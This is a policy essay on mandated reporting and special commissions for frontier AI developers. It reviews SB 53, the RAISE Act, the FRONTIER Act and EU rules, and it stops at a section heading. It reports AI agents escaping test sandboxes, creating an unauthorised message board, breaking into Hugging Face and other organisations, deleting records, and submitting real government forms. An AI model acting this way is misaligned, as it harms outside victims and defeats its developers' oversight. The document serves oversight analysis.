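# Mandated Reporting and Special Commissions as Oversight Tools for Frontier AI Developers

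## What AI developers know and lawmakers do not

Mandated reporting and special commissions are two ways for governments to get information about the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Mandated reporting legally requires a company to disclose certain facts, either on a schedule or after a specified event. A special commission is a group of experts that a government or legislature appoints after a failure and gives the power to obtain evidence. Versions of both have existed in aviation, nuclear power and finance for decades, but their use for AI is recent. Both tools respond to information asymmetry, where the supervised party knows more about the relevant facts than its supervisor does.

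Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Laws usually identify them by computing power, revenue or spending. A legislature, such as the United States Congress, writes the rules for these companies. A regulator, which is a public agency authorized by the legislature, applies those rules, and the legislature supervises the regulator. Information about a model therefore often passes from the company to the regulator and then to the legislature, and it can be lost at either step.

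No single federal agency in the United States is clearly in charge of overseeing frontier developers. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a piecemeal federal response. In July, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government office that evaluates frontier models in partnership with their developers, lost its director of three months. The White House was discussing voluntary standards with the companies and considering an independent regulator, while members of Congress introduced their own bills. By October there was also a Super Intelligence Force, a new unit that President Trump assigned to oversee AI development and safety (Ghaffary, *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*). States also legislate, and California has a frontier AI law in force.

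### Hidden facts, hidden conduct and missing expertise

What lawmakers lack is of three kinds, and a remedy for one may do little for the others.

Outsiders cannot observe some facts about a model or its developer, such as the results of safety tests and the existence of unreleased models. A developer can train, test and use a model internally without the public knowing, so a law that requires reporting only when a product goes on sale will miss some of the most capable systems.

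Hidden conduct is what the company does, especially whether it follows its own safety rules. Economists who study contracts make a similar distinction between hidden information and hidden action. A dispute from February 2026 shows why conduct is hard to check from outside. Fortune (2026) reported that a watchdog group alleged OpenAI had broken California's AI law by releasing a model called GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it believed it had complied. Part of the dispute concerned a statement in the model's safety report, which OpenAI said only clarified ambiguous language in its Preparedness Framework, the company's own rules for dangerous capabilities. The state would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Outsiders could compare the two published documents and find a discrepancy, but the evidence of what OpenAI's staff had done, and why, was inside the company.

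Even complete disclosure does not give lawmakers the expertise to interpret what they receive. In September 2026 Anthropic published results from tests it had built to recreate a failure of its model Claude Mythos 5. In one test, the model was willing to take a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, compared with roughly 30 percent for two newer models. Anthropic wrote that uncertainty about its own test set-up made it hard to know how concerning the 30 percent figure was. A legislator given the same figure would be even less able to judge whether it called for a new law, a delayed release or no action.

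Regular reports, due on a fixed schedule or at a routine step such as a model release, mainly disclose hidden facts. They also help somewhat with hidden conduct, because outsiders can hold a company to rules it has put in writing. Special reports, due within a set time after a specified event, disclose facts about events that nobody could have scheduled, and sometimes the conduct behind them. But the company writes both kinds of report, and readers don't learn from either how to interpret it.

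Members of a commission can bring expertise that lawmakers lack and turn a technical record into findings that a legislature can use. If the law lets them issue subpoenas, which are legally enforceable orders to testify or hand over documents, they can also examine conduct that the company left out of its reports. But a commission of this kind starts late, because it is appointed only after something has gone wrong and someone has found out.

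### Police patrols and fire alarms

Political scientists' standard terms for routine checks and responses to trouble come from Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz's 1984 paper *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an executive agency's activities on its own initiative. It reads documents, commissions studies and holds hearings, hoping to catch violations and deter others. In "fire alarm" oversight, Congress does less looking of its own. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress itself. The paper argued that the many scholars who believed Congress neglected its duty to supervise agencies had been looking only for police patrol oversight.

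McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators have good reason to prefer alarms. Legislators on patrol spend much of their time examining conduct that troubles nobody, which earns them little credit, and because they examine only a sample, they can still miss violations that voters care about. An alarm system leaves much of the work of detecting violations to the people who complain. McCubbins and Schwartz also thought that alarms often served a law's purposes better, since statutes tend to be vague and complaints show what they mean in particular cases. They conceded that alarms favour individuals and organised interests over the public at large.

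The distinction between police-patrol and fire-alarm oversight was developed for Congress and government agencies, so it needs some adjustment to fit private AI companies. A regular report is a kind of patrol because it arrives whether or not anyone has complained, but the company inspects itself and the overseer reads the result. A special report is a fire alarm that the company must sound itself. A commission comes after the alarm and investigates one event far more thoroughly than a routine inspection could.

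Relying on AI companies to report their own failures looks odd, since they have the most to lose from disclosure. The case for doing so is that the people and organisations harmed may not notice the harm or know who caused it, and the incidents of 2026 include examples of both. In their account of fire-alarm oversight, McCubbins and Schwartz could mostly assume that victims would know these things. A farmer who loses a subsidy, for example, knows which agency took it away.

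### The intrusion into Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform on which developers share AI models and datasets. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, was the first public report of the intrusion into part of its production systems, which the company had detected earlier that week. An autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire operation over a weekend and gained access to a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face used its own AI agents to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. It reported the incident to law enforcement but could not establish which model had powered the attacker.

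Five days later, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models were responsible. The company had been testing their hacking ability in an environment meant to keep them off the open internet, and had reduced some of their usual refusals for the test. The models got out and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test. One of them was GPT‑5.6 Sol. Another was a more capable model that OpenAI had not released or, at that point, named.

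Fortune (2026) described the announcement as a basic overview that did not cover everything the AI had done, and reported that executives elsewhere in the industry were demanding more information. On 28 July, OpenAI added that the unnamed model was a research prototype it had never intended to release, and that the models had also entered four accounts on four other services during the incident. Reuters then reported that the agent had compromised a client of the technology firm Modal, according to Lau and colleagues.

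A much fuller account followed on 26 August, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report. This account starts earlier, in the spring. On 12 May, during training, an agent left a note for other agents in a shared software tool, which grew into an unauthorised message board. In late May an internal team observed an agent using the board and saw forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know that the board existed, or did not understand its significance. Staff repaired the immediate faults and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were back on the internet, and over 11 and 12 July they spread through Hugging Face's systems.

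Hugging Face, the victim, knew about the break-in before OpenAI did, though OpenAI's models had carried it out. OpenAI's monitoring raised the alert that led to the discovery on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had gone public. Staff made the connection on 20 July, and the company notified Hugging Face and disclosed its part by the following day.

Fire-alarm oversight, which relies on affected parties to complain, about half worked in this incident. Hugging Face noticed the harm and promptly said so, but it could not trace the source, which only OpenAI's records could reveal. No victim could have complained about the warning signs in May, because they concern who inside OpenAI saw what and whom they told. OpenAI's July statement does not mention these signs. They are public because the company chose to publish them, and the evidence for them is weaker than for the rest of the story.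 CrowdStrike, a security firm working for OpenAI, helped to validate the account of what the models did, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published a separate investigation of the models' behaviour, but the account of what OpenAI's own people knew in May comes from OpenAI.

### Anthropic's July disclosure and its revision

OpenAI's announcement prompted its competitor Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic published its account on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. Staff stopped all cybersecurity tests that day, and by the next day they had identified three incidents in which a model had entered a real organisation's systems.

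The tests were exercises in which a model attacks a fictional company to retrieve secret information. Claude was told that it had no internet access. It did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that built the exercises, and it attacked real targets. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, the model obtained credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of a company's live data. In another, a model published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. In the third, the model broke into a company's application and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

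Anthropic notified Irregular and the three organisations on 27 July. It reached two of the three, and neither had detected anything. The earliest incidents dated from April, so for about three months regulators and legislators had no complaint to act on. Without OpenAI's disclosure, they might have had none for longer. It is less clear whether anyone inside the two firms had noticed something odd. Rep. Casar's office asked Anthropic about this again in a follow-up letter because the company's first reply had not addressed it.

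The July account was incomplete. In August, while assembling transcripts for an outside review by METR, Anthropic found test runs that its search had missed, including a fourth incident, from January 2026. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a first pass had flagged, and found nothing else of similar severity. The September follow-up also states that one of the models had deleted records belonging to the company it attacked, a detail absent from the July post.

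More important for anyone who relies on such reports, Anthropic changed its explanation of the cause. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from its developer's intentions. It based this largely on the models' written reasoning, in which they repeatedly described the real internet as part of a simulation. Anthropic then ran further experiments, such as restarting a model from chosen points in the record and altering the evidence to see whether it would act differently. Making it clearer that the surroundings were real did not meaningfully change Mythos 5's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing.

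A legislator who read the July post on the day it appeared would have learned the company's best understanding at the time, which was wrong about the cause. Correcting the error took weeks of experiments by people with full access to the models. Anthropic said its first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose quickly, and any law that sets a short deadline will involve the same trade-off.

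### The October disclosures

In October, Anthropic disclosed further incidents, some of them on government websites. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes the one that drew the most notice. Anthropic had set a model to complete a mock-up of an American government form. The mock-up did not load, so the model found the real form on the State Department's live site and submitted it there. It did so 20 times, in May and August, each time with an incomplete visa application. The department processed none of them and said that its systems had not been compromised. Federal guidance, also from October, calls this type of event a control incident, in which an AI agent takes significant uninstructed actions that breach its operator's limits or weaken human oversight.

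The government learned of these events from Anthropic. According to a White House statement of 9 October, quoted by Ghaffary, Anthropic contacted the Super Intelligence Force that day about incidents the company had discovered in late September. Anthropic published its report the same day. The report named none of the outside bodies involved, which Anthropic said was at the request of some of them.

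During a test that used randomly selected websites, an Anthropic model sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July, posing as a person who might have information. The tip was marked as spam and never reached the unit that vets leads. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, shut down the automated testing process responsible, and told the police on 7 October. The police then disclosed the incident before the company's report, citing transparency, and criticised the delay. The dates come from a police statement reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*.

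Anthropic said that the incidents all did little practical harm, and the police account supports this for the tip. The delay is more serious, and most of it came before anyone at Anthropic knew there was something to report. The tip went undiscovered for 72 days, and the police heard about it nine days after that. The January incident likewise went undiscovered until August, and the April ones until July. In these cases the developer held the records but had not yet found the incidents in them, which differs from the usual picture of information asymmetry, where the developer knows something the overseer does not. A duty to search the records might therefore have brought the incidents to light sooner, while a duty to report what the company already knew would not have.

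## Regular reports: what developers must file and how often

Having to file regular reports gives a developer's staff a reason to examine their systems even when they believe nothing has gone wrong. How much this reveals depends on which companies must file, what the reports must include, and who reads them.

### The Defense Production Act episode

The first American attempt to require regular reports from AI developers lasted less than fifteen months. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents power over industry for national defence, including the right to demand information. The order required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. An operation is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, and 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips would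 need about a month to perform that many. Companies had to describe their training activities, how they protected their models from theft, and the results of their safety tests.

In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have required these reports every quarter. According to Insurance Journal (2024), the proposal covered the development of frontier models and large computing clusters, cybersecurity measures, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model. For example, testers might check whether a model made it easier for a non-expert to develop a chemical or biological weapon. Each report would also have listed training runs planned for the following six months.

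The bureau never issued a final rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the reporting programme ended. A statute would have been harder to undo, because only Congress can repeal one. The proposal would also have required companies to give notice of models they had not yet begun to train, a requirement that later American laws left out.

### Which companies must file

American frontier AI laws identify the models they cover by the computing power used to train them, and separate large developers from small ones by revenue. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since January 2026, defines a frontier developer as a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Most of its duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose gross revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeded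 $500 million in the previous calendar year.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 covered companies that had spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislative leaders agreed to amendments, which replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which requires annual independent compliance audits starting in 2028, according to *United States*, an overview of the new requirements by the lawyer Jonathan Tam. He adds that Connecticut has taken a narrower approach, based on internal channels for reporting risks and protection for whistleblowers.

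The European Union's computing threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 operations. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than that poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm, regardless of the developer's revenue.

The United States has no comparable federal law. The most detailed bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), adopts the 10^26 threshold and sorts companies into three tiers. Any company above the threshold is a frontier developer. It is also a large frontier developer if, over the previous 36 months, it had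 more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The corresponding figures for a very large frontier developer are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending.

Daniel King, a research fellow at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill but objects that its top tier covers only developers that meet both a revenue threshold and a spending threshold. A research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything and still fall outside that tier. King proposes that meeting either threshold should be enough.

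The gap is wider than King's example suggests. A company with no revenue would also fall outside the middle tier, where most of the bill's scheduled duties begin. It would have to publish a report when it released a model, but not if it used the model only in-house. In that case, it would have to file only incident reports. SB 53 has a similar gap because its main duties also depend on revenue.

Other proposals avoid this problem. In the autumn of 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal AI law. It would cover any company above 10^26 operations that had spent at least $100 million on training models in the past year. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) reports that Anthropic's policy framework would cover companies that train very large models and have either $500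 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual spending on AI research.

King also criticizes the July text for letting the official in charge raise the computing threshold of 10^26 operations but never lower it. If better methods let a developer build an equally capable model with less computing power, that model could fall outside the law. King would allow the threshold to be lowered too and would add tests of what a model can do. ARI likewise calls computing power an imperfect proxy and wants the regulator to move towards a definition based on capabilities. Such a definition would follow the risk more closely, but companies could not apply it until they had a model to test, whereas they can count operations before training begins.

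### What developers publish

The most widely adopted requirement is a frontier AI framework, a document in which a company explains how it identifies and limits severe risks. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, finds signs of consensus on writing and publishing these frameworks. Both SB 53 and the FRONTIER Act require large developers to publish one, follow it and review it at least once a year. A company that significantly changes its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days.

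The FRONTIER Act leaves much of the framework's content to the company. The framework must state the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's abilities potentially catastrophic, but the bill does not set them. It must also explain how the company tests for those abilities and how it uses the results to decide whether to release a model or use it internally, and it must cover cybersecurity, outside assessment and incident response. The bill relies on licensed outside bodies to assess whether the largest companies' safety practices are adequate.

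A second document is due whenever a company releases a new or substantially changed model. The July text lists eleven items it must include. Seven describe the product or how to contact its maker, such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses. Much of this would appear in ordinary marketing. The other four concern safety and require the company to describe each assessment of catastrophic risk, give the results, say how much it used outside assessors, and list any other steps it took under its framework.

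All frontier developers would have to publish this report. The smallest might have little to put under the safety items, because those items refer to a framework that the bill does not require them to write. SB 53 addresses this by requiring only large developers to report on their risk assessments.

Companies may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive details from what they publish. SB 53 makes them explain each redaction and keep the redacted text for five years. The FRONTIER Act would also make them send the complete version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. With only the redacted copy, an official would have to trust the company's explanation of what it had left out. The bill would also let a company delay publication when it supplies a model under a confidentiality agreement for security reasons, if the Under Secretary receives the report on time.

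Companies can voluntarily follow the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they meet duties in the AI Act that have applied since August 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the Code, and Meta refused. Before placing a model with systemic risk on the European market, a signatory sends the EU's AI Office a model report, which describes the model, the company's risk assessment and safeguards, and why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable. Signatories update the reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as when a model has not changed. They publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

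The American approach gives journalists and watchdog groups more information, while the European one gives a regulator more detail. For example, the watchdog group's complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex relied on documents that OpenAI had published. If OpenAI had instead filed a confidential model report, only officials could have made the comparison.

| Law or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Companies covered | Scheduled filings | Recipients |
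|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million annual revenue | Framework, reviewed yearly; report at each release; summary of internal-use risks every three months | Public for the framework and release report; state Office of Emergency Services for the summary |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | As in California | Largely as in California, plus a statement of who owns the company | Public; an office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
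| EU Code of Practice | Voluntary route to meeting duties that have applied since August 2025 | Signatories with models presumed to pose systemic risk above 10^25 operations | Framework, reviewed yearly; model report before release, usually updated every six months for the most capable models | AI Office; public summaries where needed |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Not enacted; under revision | Over 10^26 operations, with tiers based on revenue and spending | Framework, reviewed yearly; report at each release; summary of internal-use risks every three months; yearly registration | Public for the framework and release report; Under Secretary of Commerce for the summary |
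| ARI blueprint | Proposal | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million a year on training | Published framework; quarterly filing on automated AI research | Federal regulator, with a public summary of one part |

### Models that stay inside the company

A report due at release cannot cover a developer's internal use of its own models, including unreleased ones. ARI argues that there is already evidence of models reaching dangerous levels of capability in internal use before public release.

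The Hugging Face intrusion is a clear example, because the research prototype involved would never have required a release report. Legislation written in response to the intrusion can still fail to cover such a model. Two days after OpenAI admitted its part, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing power to train and earned the operator at least $500 million in the previous year from offering them to others. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the breach began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model, while the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents in such tests.

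SB 53 requires a large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary every three months of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use of its own models. The company may choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The FRONTIER Act has almost the same provision, but the summaries would go to the Under Secretary, who would have to agree to any different schedule. State attorneys general could ask to receive the summaries too.

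Both laws give the company a good deal of discretion. California's law refers to "any assessment", so a company that had assessed little would have little to summarise. The FRONTIER Act does not specify the length or detail of a summary, although it would allow the Under Secretary to prescribe formats.

Catastrophic risk also has a narrow meaning. In the July text, it is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have acted in one of a few ways, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. The incomplete visa applications that an Anthropic model submitted were far below that level of harm. An assessor might have treated them as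 a warning about how the model would behave with more at stake, but the bill would not have required the company to list them.

A quarterly filing might have helped in the OpenAI case. The warning signs appeared in May, so a summary covering April to June would have been due shortly before the July intrusion. If OpenAI had included the agents' message board and their internet access in that summary, a regulator could have asked whether the company had fixed the problem before it resumed testing.

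It might well have mentioned neither, since the staff writing the summary could have overlooked the same things as the leaders who handled the 5 July incident. The first warning sign also came only two months before the intrusion, so with different quarterly filing dates, the whole sequence could have fallen between two reports. A regular report on internal use is therefore better suited to detecting slow changes, such as a gradual loss of human supervision, than a fault that develops over a few weeks.

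### AI that helps build AI

The slow change of most concern in recent proposals is the automation of AI research. Developers already use their models to write code and run experiments for the next generation. If models take over enough of this work, each generation could help build a more capable one with little human involvement, a process known as recursive self-improvement. An outsider who saw only the released models would not know how much of the work people had done or checked.

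ARI lists five risks that every framework should cover: automated research, weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control. It wants a separate reporting programme only for automated research. ARI argues that faster research could speed up the other four dangers and outpace the government's schedule for updating safety standards. It also expects human oversight to shrink as automation grows, which would make a reporting system harder to establish later. Finally, ARI points out that experts disagree about whether automated research would accelerate sharply or stall. The evidence that could settle this is inside companies that have an incentive to keep it private.

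ARI based its plan on the reporting system for companies listed on American stock exchanges. These companies file a quarterly report, the 10-Q, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and a shorter report, the 8-K, after certain important events. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026), published in the trade publication Defense One, described the plan as a way to give Washington a closer look at AI's role in developing new models. Developers would report every quarter on the automation of their research. If they discovered a material change between filings, they would have four business days to report it.

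The quarterly filing would consist mainly of quantities that an examiner could check against company records, such as the share of computing power devoted to work that AI systems do autonomously and the share of the systems' output that a person examined. Companies could supplement these figures with their own estimates, such as the number of hours a human researcher would have needed for the same work. They would also report whether their staff still had meaningful oversight. ARI's conditions for this include that people can step in before an AI system's output enters the wider research process, and that the volume of output leaves a supervisor time to assess each action properly.

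Suppose a company's autonomous share of computing power rose from 20 to 50 percent over two quarters, while the share of output that people examined fell from 10 to 2 percent. These invented figures show why ARI wants both measures. A regulator would learn from the first that automation was growing, and from the second that human checking was not keeping up. Neither measure would show whether the research was dangerous, but with both, the regulator would have a specific reason to inspect the company without first having to understand the research.

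Most of the filing would stay confidential. Companies would publish summaries of only the part on safety, evaluation and oversight, which ARI considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The government would combine the companies' data into an annual public report. Combining the data would protect trade secrets, but with only a handful of companies covered, the government would have to leave out a good deal to keep readers from working out which company a figure came from.

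Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act would likewise add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, according to a Politico report relayed in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The July text requires no separate filing on this subject, so a company would cover automated research in its filings only if it considered such research a source of catastrophic risk. The revision would also widen the duty to report incidents and displace only state laws weaker than the federal one.

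Trahan published a section-by-section outline of the revision on 19 November, but the bill text was still not out by 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not formally joined the new version by 4 December. It also describes the bill as the least prescriptive of the three main frontier bills, because the bill sets no binding federal safety standards. Its disclosure duties therefore matter more, since a regulator without standards to enforce depends heavily on what companies tell it.

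Two other bills would give the government duties or powers concerning automated research. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal measurement agency, track how AI contributes to building AI. The Office of Rep. Whitesides presents the bill as a response to a July statement in which more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, goes further and would let the government require companies to keep the growth of their models' capabilities within set bounds and to maintain specified levels of human oversight, according to Hashim and colleagues. To enforce such limits, officials would need regular measurements of the kind that ARI proposes.

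### Early filings in California

SB 53 is the only American frontier law in force long enough to have produced filings. Its most distinctive filings, quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, are exempt from California's public records law. OpenAI's revenue is far above the $500 million threshold, so it already had to submit these summaries to the state during the spring of 2026. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI mentioned the agents' message board or their internet access in any of them.

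The state's own reporting will not fill this gap soon. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual report with anonymised, combined information about critical safety incidents, the events that trigger a special report. The law does not require the annual report to cover the quarterly summaries. The FRONTIER Act repeats this arrangement at the federal level, with an annual report to Congress and the president from 2028 that need cover only incidents. Congress could therefore require quarterly filings on internal use without ever learning what they contained, unless someone requested more.

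The public filings have so far been somewhat more useful than the confidential ones. They made the GPT-5.3-Codex complaint possible but could not settle it. That is a reasonable result for a publication requirement, but it doesn't show whether the confidential filings work, and those are the part of SB 53 that legislators are copying in newer bills.

### Paperwork or knowledge

Critics of mandatory reports can argue that fixed forms produce paperwork rather than useful information, because legislators choose the questions before they know how the next failure will happen and companies learn to answer in standard language that satisfies them. The incidents of 2026 give this objection some support. None of the eleven items in the FRONTIER Act's release report covers anything like the misunderstanding over internet access that led Anthropic's models to attack real organisations.

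Germer (2026) makes a related criticism in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*. Germer considers the FRONTIER Act a meaningful step forward, but argues that oversight begins too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time of the events. A company that writes its quarterly summary from memory can leave out whatever its staff forgot or never understood. If it has to keep records as the work happens, an examiner can later check the summary against them.

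*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) argues that standard disclosures could build trust in AI and speed its adoption, just as financial reporting standards helped securities markets develop. When every company answers the same question in the same way, readers can compare companies, check each one against its earlier filings, and notice when an answer is blank or has changed. To keep the questions from becoming obsolete, ARI's plan would put only broad categories in the statute and leave the detailed measurements to regulators, who can revise them faster than Congress can amend a law.

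A weakness in the comparison with finance is that AI developers have no agreed unit for catastrophic risk, whereas accountants have money and long-established rules for counting it. Requiring every company to report a figure like the 30 percent in Anthropic's September tests would not make such figures easier to interpret, and companies using different tests would produce numbers that only looked comparable.

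Forms should therefore work best for things a company can count consistently, such as computing power used without human direction or the proportion of AI output that staff reviewed. They also affect what a company records, because it cannot report a review rate unless it logs its reviews. Forms suit judgements about catastrophic risk less well, and the quarterly filings under both SB 53 and the July text of the FRONTIER Act are summaries of such judgements. The Under Secretary, who would have the power to prescribe formats, could improve the federal version without a change to the bill by requiring a few counted quantities alongside the company's own assessment.

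## Special reports: what counts as an incident and when it must be reported

A quarterly filing can miss a failure that develops over a few weeks, as OpenAI's did between May and July. Special reports are meant for such events. They come too late to prevent the original failure, but *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) points out that they can limit further harm and expose weaknesses in a company's controls.

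Drafters of an incident-reporting duty must decide which events trigger a report, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts, and whether the company must later correct or complete its report. These choices depend on one another. A 24-hour deadline achieves little if hardly any events meet the definition of an incident. Broadening the definition doesn't help much either if the period starts only when the company happens to notice an incident.

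### What counts as an incident

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, set out the four kinds of event that qualify:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury (the weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever copies them has the model)
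- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the category on deception can apply before anyone has come to harm. Late amendments to the California bill narrowed some of the categories to events that result in harm, according to a California Legislature analysis. New York's RAISE Act, as amended, uses California's definition. An earlier version of the New York act tied safety incidents to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or to $1 billion in damage.

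The EU AI Act also defines a "serious incident" by the harm it causes. The term covers an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies its own weights out of the company's systems.

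The July text of the FRONTIER Act follows California's list closely but leaves out the references to death and bodily injury. Any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights or loss of control of the model would therefore require a report. The bill does not define loss of control.

Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act dates from 25 June 2026, three weeks before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion into its systems. According to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026), developers would have to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, but the Commerce Department would decide which models the bill covers and how serious an event must be to require a report. PYMNTS reported separately that the events named in the bill include attempts by a model to evade human oversight.

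Some of the most careful definitions come from voluntary guidance. On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published ten practices for organisations that train or test AI agents. The document introduced the term "control incident" for an agent's significant uninstructed breach of its operator's limits or of human oversight. It also covers near misses, which National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes as events that did not become control incidents but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer notes that an event can qualify as a control incident even if it affects nobody outside the company.

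An action is "uninstructed" if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If hidden text on a malicious web page tricks an agent into leaking files, the guidance treats the leak as instructed, so it is not primarily a control incident. Hoefer thinks the distinction is careful, because a system that someone has manipulated differs from one that crossed a boundary unprompted. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security firm Mitiga takes the victim's side and calls the exclusion a blind spot. The distinction helps researchers who want to know why models misbehave, but the organisation that lost the files would want a report either way.

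The White House has used stronger language than the agencies. After Anthropic's October disclosures, the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and quickly remedy any harm. Days later, the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process for doing so. No statute backs the demand. The leading companies have also signed a nonbinding agreement with the White House on responsible development, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026).

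Of these rules, only SB 53 and the EU AI Act bind developers now. The RAISE Act will also bind them starting in January 2027. The FRONTIER Act, which went to committee the day it was introduced, and Moran's proposal are only bills.

| Rule | Events that trigger a report | Clock starts | Deadline | Binding in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mostly death, injury or catastrophic harm; also deception of the developer that materially raises catastrophic risk | Discovery | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Yes |
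| RAISE Act as amended | As in California | Determination that an incident occurred | 72 hours | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Death and other serious harms; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Awareness that the model was involved | Act: without undue delay; Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Act yes; Code voluntary |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | California's list without the requirement of death or injury | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No |
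| AI Incident Reporting Act | Dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents, above thresholds set by the Commerce Department | Discovery | 7 days | No |
| NIST, NSA and CISA guidance | Control incidents and near misses | Not specified | None | No |
| White House demand | Incidents involving a developer's models | Not specified | "Immediately" | No |

### The clock, the deadline and the duty to update

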